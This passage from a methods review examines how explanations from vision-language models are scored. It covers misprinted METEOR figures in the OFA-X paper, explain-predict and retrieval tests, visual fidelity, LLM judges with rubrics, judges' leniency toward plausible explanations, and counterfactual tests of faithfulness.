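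Plüster and colleagues also report "scaled" scores, multiplying each explanation's score by 1 if the answer is right and by 0 if it is wrong. For OFA-X on VCR, this should give a CIDEr of about 34.5, the filtered score times accuracy (48.5 × 0.712). The published figure is 14.4, which matches the unfiltered score times accuracy (20.2 × 0.712), so the calculation apparently penalised wrong answers twice.

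### A METEOR column with ROUGE-L figures

Copying errors can also mislead readers. In the main results table of the OFA-X paper, the METEOR column for VCR lists the earlier systems' ROUGE-L scores, as the e-ViL tables and the NLX-GPT appendix show. Those scores are all above 20, so OFA-X, at 12.2, looks worse than every earlier system.

| System on VCR | METEOR as printed in the OFA-X paper | Correct METEOR | ROUGE-L |
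|---|---|---|---|
| PJ-X | 20.5 | 16.4 | 20.5 |
| FME | 22.7 | 17.3 | 22.7 |
| e-UG | 22.5 | 11.8 | 22.5 |
| NLX-GPT | 26.4 | 12.2 | 26.4 |
| OFA-X | 12.2 | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| OFA-X, multi-task | 11.3 | 11.3 | 24.3 |

OFA-X therefore ties with NLX-GPT and is slightly ahead of e-UG, instead of trailing them by 14 and 10 points. It is still behind PJ-X and FME.

The order of columns probably caused the mistake. Sammani and colleagues put ROUGE-L before METEOR in their main table of filtered scores but after it in their VCR appendix. Plüster and colleagues took their baselines from that paper, and their own appendix has ROUGE-L first. Copying the VCR rows without reordering them would swap the two metrics for all four earlier systems, as happens in the later appendix. Each of these systems also has a higher ROUGE-L than METEOR on the other two datasets, and the order appears to reverse only on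 VCR.

Plüster and colleagues observe that OFA-X does not lead on every automatic metric despite its high human ratings, and they take this as evidence that such metrics do not fully reflect quality. The misprinted column makes the disagreement look much larger than it is, but their conclusion still holds after the correction. PJ-X still has a higher METEOR score than OFA-X on VCR but a much lower human rating, and e-UG has a higher METEOR score than OFA-X on e-SNLI-VE.

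The e-ViL composite would not reveal the error. NGRAMScore treats its four components alike, so swapping ROUGE-L and METEOR leaves the automatic S_E unchanged.

### Reading a published score

Interpreting NLX-GPT's BERTScore of 80.3 on VCR requires several details, not all of which the paper gives. Sammani and colleagues do not name the encoder, so it is unclear whether the score is comparable with those in other papers. The score covers only answers that passed the 0.92 threshold, and without this filter it is 77.1. Each explanation has one reference. The paper limits the question, answer and explanation to 60 tokens in total, but does not give the explanations' average length.

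NLX-GPT scored 80.3, only 1.4 points above the 78.9 scored by e-ViL's blind baseline, a model that received no image. The comparison is rough because the two scores cover different items. Without the baseline, a reader might take 80.3 as a sign that NLX-GPT describes images well.

For the overlap metrics, readers need the name and version of the package and its tokeniser. In the 2023 survey, Schmidtová and colleagues found no implementation details in 63.6% of the papers that used BLEU and 62.6% of those that used ROUGE. For CIDEr, readers also need to know where the rarity weights came from. If the package uses CIDEr-D, they need the length of the explanations too, because CIDEr-D has a length penalty.

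Schmidtová and colleagues recommend that researchers report these settings and release their systems' full outputs. The outputs are more useful than the settings because later researchers can rescore every system with the same code and check the explanations against the images. Sammani and colleagues posted NLX-GPT's results online, and Plüster and colleagues used them to compare the two models on the first 27 VQA-X examples. When asked whether it was raining, NLX-GPT answered "no", giving as its reasons that the ground was dry and people were using umbrellas. A reader can see the problem with that explanation without a metric.

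## Whether other measures judge validity better

A metric that often disagrees with people may still be the best available, so the case against text overlap depends partly on how well the alternatives perform. Several need no reference explanation. Some test whether an explanation leads a reader to the answer, and others test whether the image supports the explanation's claims. The newest have a model make the whole judgement.

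### Predicting the answer from the explanation

If an explanation gives enough reason for an answer, someone who can't see the picture should be able to work out the answer from it. Sammani and colleagues used this idea for the explain-predict test, introduced with NLX-GPT. They gave DistilBERT, a small text-only network, the question and the model's explanation without the answer, and had it choose among all the answers in the dataset. For example, from "what animal is this?" and "it has a long neck and black spots", the network predicts "giraffe". The table shows how often the prediction was right. ACT-X is a dataset of explanations for activities in photographs.

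| Dataset | Reference explanations | NLX-GPT's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-X | 86.4% | 77.8% |
| e-SNLI-VE | 93.1% | 73.4% |
| ACT-X | 65.1% | 48.1% |

The references score higher on e-SNLI-VE than on VQA-X, but people rated them lower on e-SNLI-VE (76.2) than on VQA-X (84.5). One likely reason is that e-SNLI-VE has only three labels, and a stock phrase like "just because … does not mean" is enough to identify the neutral label even if the rest of the sentence makes no sense. Scores from different datasets are therefore not comparable.

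The gap between a model's score and the references' score may be more informative. NLX-GPT scores 19.7 points below the references on e-SNLI-VE and 8.5 points below on VQA-X. The gap in human ratings is also larger on e-SNLI-VE (8.8 points, compared with 1.3 on VQA-X), although different workers rated the two. The paper's main text does not directly compare the test with human ratings.

DistilBERT does not take the image as input, so a false explanation can pass. For example, "There is a person riding a surfboard on a wave" leads to the answer "surfing" even though the photograph shows a dog. "Because it is surfing" would also pass, although it gives no reason for the answer.

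Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026), in *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, applied the same idea to the longer reasoning that current models write before they answer. A language model received only the question and the reasoning, and had to answer without outside knowledge or assumptions about the image. Five people did the same task for 50 items each as a check on the model.

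| Comparison | Same answer |
|---|---|
| Judge and vision-language model | 94.3% |
| People and vision-language model | 86.2% |
| People and judge | 83.3% |
| Judge and correct answer | 76.4% |
| Vision-language model and correct answer | 75.9% |
| People and correct answer | 69.5% |

The 83.3% agreement suggests that the judge assesses the text much as people do. It doesn't show that either can recognise a valid explanation, because the people didn't see the images.

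The judge also repeats the model's mistakes. The model was wrong on 24.1% of the items, and the judge disagreed with it on only 5.7%. If these rates cover the same items, the judge repeated at least three quarters of the model's wrong answers. In those cases, the reasoning was enough to support a false answer.

Sammani and colleagues count a rationale as sufficient only when it leads the judge to the correct answer, so the sufficiency score is almost the same as the model's accuracy. The score is most useful where it differs from accuracy. On WeMath, a set of visual mathematics problems, the judge did worse than some of the models, probably because those models had left steps out of their reasoning. The test may be too easy to pass, since reasoning often ends by stating the answer and the paper does not mention removing it.

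### Comparing explanations across similar images

The other test in the NLX-GPT paper, the retrieval-based attack, checks for explanations that depend too little on the image. It uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to find the images closest to a question such as "is this a healthy meal?" NLX-GPT then answers the question and explains its answer for each image. A sentence encoder turns the explanations into vectors, and the score is the average cosine between pairs of vectors, on a scale from 0 to 100. A model that wrote the same explanation for every image would score 100, the worst possible result.

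With five images per question, NLX-GPT scored 47.8 on VQA-X and 67.2 on e-SNLI-VE. In a second version of the test, which keeps the image the same and varies the questions, it scored 44.6 on VQA-X and 39.8 on e-SNLI-VE.

The test needs no references or labels, but a repeated explanation isn't always bad. If all five photographs show salads, "it contains vegetables" may be a good explanation every time. On e-SNLI-VE, explanations often repeat the hypothesis, which stays the same for all five images, so the format probably accounts for some of the 67.2. A model could also get a better score by inventing a different detail for each picture. Measuring how much reference explanations vary across similar images would give a fairer baseline. Even then, the test would only measure a model's general tendency to repeat explanations and could not identify which ones are valid.

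### Checking each claim against the image

*Believing without Seeing* checks an explanation's claims directly against the image. GPT-4o turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions, each worded so that "yes" confirms a detail in the explanation. A verifier, also GPT-4o by default, then answers each question from the image.

- Visual fidelity = number of "yes" answers / number of questions

If GPT-4o split the false surfing explanation into three questions (is there a person, a surfboard, a wave?), the explanation would score 0.67. The valid explanation, about an animal standing on a board in the surf, would score 1. None of the five similarity metrics ranked the valid explanation higher with a single reference. But the score depends on how GPT-4o splits the sentence. If it produced only one question, whether a person is riding a surfboard on a wave, the false explanation would score 0.

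An irrelevant statement can also get the top fidelity score if it is true. The researchers therefore add a second score, contrastiveness, which measures how strongly the explanation favours the chosen answer. They first mask any answer options that appear in the explanation, then turn each option into a statement. A language model estimates how likely each statement is, given the explanation. This model is trained to recognise when one text implies another.

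- Contrastiveness = probability for the chosen answer / sum of the probabilities for all the answers

In one example, a model gives the answer "noon" for a photograph when the correct answer is "afternoon". Its explanation mentions a clock but not the time on it. The explanation implies "noon" with a probability of 0.98 but also "afternoon" with a probability of 0.72, so its contrastiveness is only 0.57.

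Four explanations of the answer "surfing" illustrate how the two scores detect different weaknesses. The fidelity values assume the three questions above and a cloudy sky. The last column shows what the method should produce.

| Explanation | Leads to the answer | Visual fidelity | Contrastiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "there is a person riding a surfboard on a wave" | yes | 0.67 | high |
| "the animal is standing on a board in the surf" | yes | 1 | high |
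| "because it is surfing" | yes | 1 | low, after masking |
| "the sky is cloudy" | no | 1 | low |

Two experts, one of them an author of the paper, independently judged 100 explanations. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For fidelity, kappa was 0.68 between the two experts, and 0.51 and 0.49 between the automatic score and each expert. For contrastiveness, it was only 0.46 between the experts, and 0.44 and 0.39 between the automatic score and each expert.

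The individual steps were more accurate than these figures suggest. In a separate check of 100 explanations, experts judged 95.2% of the questions to be properly based on the explanation and image, and 95.0% of the verifier's answers to be correct. However, these explanations produced only 210 questions, or about two each. With two questions, the score can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. The comparison with the experts counted 0.5 as a pass, so an explanation with one true and one false claim would pass. This may partly explain the lower agreement.

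The researchers also tested whether the scores help people judge if a model's answer is correct. Participants saw the question, the answer and the model's explanation, but not the image. In each condition, 30 people gave 300 judgements per dataset. On A-OKVQA, showing the product of fidelity and contrastiveness raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with showing the explanation alone. Participants believed wrong answers less often (by 15.4 points) and doubted correct ones less often (by 5.3 points). Showing either score alone reduced belief in wrong answers by only about 2 to 4%, so most of the benefit came from combining them.

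This is good evidence that the scores are useful, but the participants were judging answers, not explanations. Other signals can predict whether an answer is right without using the explanation. On A-OKVQA, the probability LLaVA-v1.5 assigned to its own answer was on average 0.252 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. The corresponding gap in visual fidelity was 0.181. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set of questions from many disciplines, the gap was larger for visual fidelity (0.169) than for answer probability (0.055).

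Accuracy can also be a poor standard when the accepted answers are too narrow. An expert reviewed 20 answers that GPT-4o gave to questions from blind and low-vision people. All 20 had been marked wrong but had fidelity scores above 0.9, and the expert found 12 of them valid. In one case, the model answered "downtown Toronto" where the dataset expected "tall buildings".

### Model judges with a rubric

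A model judge can assess truth and sufficiency together. Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialChain*, tested one on yes-or-no questions about where things are in photographs, such as whether any kittens are to the right of some bread that is itself to the right of a knife. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received a list of the objects and spatial relations that people had annotated in the photograph, but not the photograph itself. It also received the correct answer and the model's answer and reasoning. It then scored the reasoning from 0 to 1 on grounding (the paper's term is "reasoning faithfulness") and on completeness.

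Six people scored 198 items with the same rubric while looking at the photographs, two people for each item. The table gives rank correlations.

| Score | Two people | Judge and one person | Judge and the average of two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Completeness | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Sousa and colleagues are too generous in concluding that the judge has reached the ceiling set by human agreement. Two people's ratings both contain noise, so a less noisy judge can agree with each of them better than they agree with each other. If the noise ceiling is instead taken as the square root of the correlation between two people, the judge's correlation with one person is about 73% of the ceiling for grounding and 85% for completeness.

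If the *e-ViL* raters had agreed with one another as well as these raters did on grounding, the same correction would put BERTScore at about 0.51 on VQA-X and 0.16 on VCR. The judge is probably better than BERTScore, but the comparison is rough because the explanations and rating scales differ. The judge also had human-made notes about each photograph, which most datasets don't provide.

The study also reports ROUGE-L scores against reference reasoning, which Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote from the same annotations. It does not correlate ROUGE-L with the human ratings, but readers can compare the two automatic measures across systems.

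| System | Length relative to the reference | ROUGE-L | Judge's grounding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained on *SpatialChain* | 0.89 | 0.450 | 0.631 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 5.89 | 0.279 | 0.585 |
| GLM-4.1-9B | 1.47 | 0.301 | 0.527 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.542 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 3.01 | 0.227 | 0.346 |

GPT-5.4 and InternVL3.5-4B have almost the same ROUGE-L, but the judge rates GPT-5.4's reasoning much higher. Its reasoning is a quarter as long as the reference, which limits how much of the reference it can match. The rank correlation between ROUGE-L and the grounding score is 0.68 across all nine systems in the study, but only 0.32 without the two systems trained on the benchmark's own reasoning. Training on that reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-4B's ROUGE-L by 61% but its grounding score by only 8%, so much of the ROUGE-L gain probably comes from style.

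*CapArena*, a study of image descriptions, is still the closest evidence to a direct test of both kinds of measure on the same human judgements. It found that VDC-Score, which relies on a language model, produced a ranking of systems closer to people's than METEOR's was.

In 56 of the 198 items, the *SpatialChain* judge gave reasoning a low grounding score when people looking at the photograph gave it a high one. This reasoning mentioned fewer spatial relations than the reasoning the judge scored higher (7.7 on average, compared with 10.4), but it was not longer or more padded. The judge can also be too lenient with restatements. One model justified a "yes" by repeating that there was a teddy bear to the right of the bears hanging from the ceiling. The judge gave this 0.5, while people gave it 0.30 on average.

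Changing the judge changes the scores considerably. Sousa and colleagues call a correct answer a shortcut if its reasoning scores 0.5 or less for grounding. For the larger of the two systems trained on the benchmark, the shortcut rate was 22.2% with the Claude judge and 46.6% with GPT-5.6. The order of the nine systems was much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between the two judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked sixth with the Claude judge and fourth with GPT-5.6, so it did not benefit from judging itself. But GPT-5.4 moved from third to first when the judge was GPT-5.6, another OpenAI model. One move doesn't establish favouritism, but it is a reason to use judges from more than one company.

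A judge can also work from the image. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) showed models a few labelled images, then asked them to classify a new one and explain their choice. GPT-5-thinking-mini saw the new image and scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. Three researchers scored a sample of 192 runs with the same rubrics. The judge's rank correlation with their average score was above 0.60 on six of the nine criteria, including 0.656 for whether the explanation picks out features that distinguish the chosen class from the others.

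Some of the nine criteria, such as conciseness and following the required format, have little to do with validity, so a tidy but false explanation could average a higher score than a true one. The judge also wasn't given the labelled examples, to save computing, so it relied on its own knowledge of flowers, pets and textures to decide which features distinguish a class. That may work for a familiar dog breed, but the judge can't check a claim about what the labelled examples have in common.

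### When judges are too generous

Judges that work only from text can give high scores to reasoning that reaches wrong answers. In *VERIFY*, Bi, Guo and colleagues (2025) collected visual puzzles, mainly from China's civil service exams, that involve finding the pattern in a set of shapes. OpenAI's o1 model answered only six of 40 sampled puzzles correctly. Three language models, without seeing the puzzles, then rated the similarity between o1's reasoning and a correct solution written by people at 6.35 to 8.35 out of 10.

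As a baseline for good reasoning, the same judges compared the human solution with expanded versions of itself. When the text included the final choice, these pairs scored between 8.45 and 9.25, while o1's reasoning scored between 7.60 and 8.35. The judges therefore scored correct reasoning only slightly higher. Much like BERTScore, they use only a small part of the scale, so a score of 8 does not mean the reasoning is correct.

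Bi and colleagues suggest that judges also reward completeness, because adding o1's final choice tended to raise its scores even though the choice was usually wrong. Scores rose with both versions of DeepSeek-R1 that they tested (for instance, from 6.35 to 7.80) but fell slightly with Llama 3.3. The experiment includes human ratings of o1's answers but not of its reasoning, and the researchers note elsewhere that a model can reason correctly and still pick the wrong option. The judges' scores are probably too high, but it is hard to say by how much.

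Judges that see the image can still be misled by a plausible explanation. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, kept the image, question and answer fixed and changed only the explanation. Judges generally accepted more wrong answers when a plausible explanation accompanied them, but they also accepted more correct ones. The explanations therefore mostly made judges more lenient, without clearly changing how well they told right from wrong. Warning the judge, or having it solve the question first, helped only to a limited extent.

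That study concerns verdicts on answers, but the problem is likely to be worse for verdicts on explanations, since a judge can't grade an explanation without reading it. Visual fidelity partly avoids this problem because its verifier receives only the image and one short question, not the explanation that the question came from.

The wording of those questions creates a different risk, because "yes" always counts in the explanation's favour. Several models in *SpatialChain* tended to answer "yes". GPT-5.4 was right on 79.7% of the questions whose correct answer was "yes" but on only 59.3% of those whose correct answer was "no". A verifier with the same bias would approve many false claims. The 95.0% accuracy in the experts' check doesn't rule this out, since a verifier that always answered "yes" would also score high accuracy if nearly all the claims were true. Rewording half the questions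 so that "no" confirms the detail would reveal the bias.

### Testing what produced the answer

None of these measures shows whether an explanation is faithful, though some of their names suggest they do. The grounding score in *SpatialChain* measures whether the reasoning fits the scene, not whether it produced the answer. A model that answers correctly with poorly grounded reasoning may have taken a shortcut, but it may also have used the right details and written few of them down.

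Sammani and colleagues describe NLX-GPT as faithful because a single network generates both the answer and the explanation. It generates the answer first, however, so the explanation cannot have influenced the answer. The same image features may have led to both, but a shared network doesn't guarantee this.

Testing faithfulness requires changing something and checking whether the answer changes. For models that reason before answering, one option is to cut the reasoning short. Sammani and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning limits of 300 and 1,024 tokens. With the shorter limit, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B fell by 11.3 points on WeMath and 7.4 points on a set of logic puzzles, but rose by 0.8 points on RealWorldQA, which tests perception of everyday scenes. The later part of the reasoning evidently contributes to answers on mathematics and logic, but much less to answers on questions closer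 to those in VQA-X.

The researchers also deleted the model's stored representation of the image partway through the reasoning. Deleting it early lowered accuracy, but deleting it after about 200 tokens made almost no difference. A model may therefore mention details late in a long explanation without referring back to the image.

These experiments test the reasoning as a whole. The counterfactual test that Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar published in 2025 is more specific, because it edits the details that the explanation cites. Suppose a model answers "surfing" and explains that the dog is standing on a surfboard. The test would remove the surfboard from the photograph and repeat the question. If the model now answers "swimming" and no longer mentions a board, the surfboard probably influenced the first answer. If it still answers "surfing" and cites the surfboard, the explanation is not faithful,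 and it is now also false.

Other results are harder to interpret. The model might still answer "surfing" but now cite the wave and the dog's stance. The surfboard may never have mattered, or it may have been one of several reasons, any of which was enough. Editing two details at once could help separate these cases. A dog standing on bare water also looks strange, and the model may react to that instead of the missing board. A useful control is to remove something of similar size that the explanation didn't mention, such as a patch of foam, and check that the answer stays the same.

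An explanation can pass this test and still be a poor reason for the answer. The classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them would pass if its explanation mentioned the snow.
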